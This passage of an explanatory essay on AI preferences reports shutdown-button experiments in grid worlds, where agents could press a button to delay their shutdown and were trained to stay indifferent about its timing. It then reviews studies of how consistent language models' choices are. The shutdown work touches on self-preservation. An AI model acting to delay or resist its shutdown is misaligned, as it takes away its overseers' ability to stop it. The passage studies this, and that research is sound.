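Thornley and several colleagues have since tried this with simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delays the agent's shutdown. They reduced the reward whenever an agent kept choosing the same shutdown time. The agents learned to vary that choice at random and still collected coins efficiently before shutdown. These agents are far simpler than a system that plans in the real world, where the gaps in its preferences would also have to survive further training.

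### Consistency in language models' choices

Researchers can also test whether existing AI systems make consistent choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then fitted utilities to the answers. The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each answer were random.

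This supports the forecast that more capable systems have fewer cycles, although nobody had tried to money-pump the models and their developers hadn't aimed for transitive preferences. It provides little evidence about completeness. A model that has to name one of two outcomes can't report that it has no preference, and if its answers are evenly split, it may be indifferent or have a gap in its preferences. Only the sweetening test could distinguish these. The questions are also hypothetical, and a model might answer them consistently without acting on the same preferences.

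*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, uses "incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from random variation between attempts rather than from a consistent bias. It found that models' failures become more incoherent in this sense the longer they spend reasoning and acting, which seems to point the other way. But a customer who reliably paid to go round the same circle of pizzas would be perfectly coherent by this measure. An agent that picked at random between the egg and the album would vary from one attempt to the next, even if it never accepted a dominated result.
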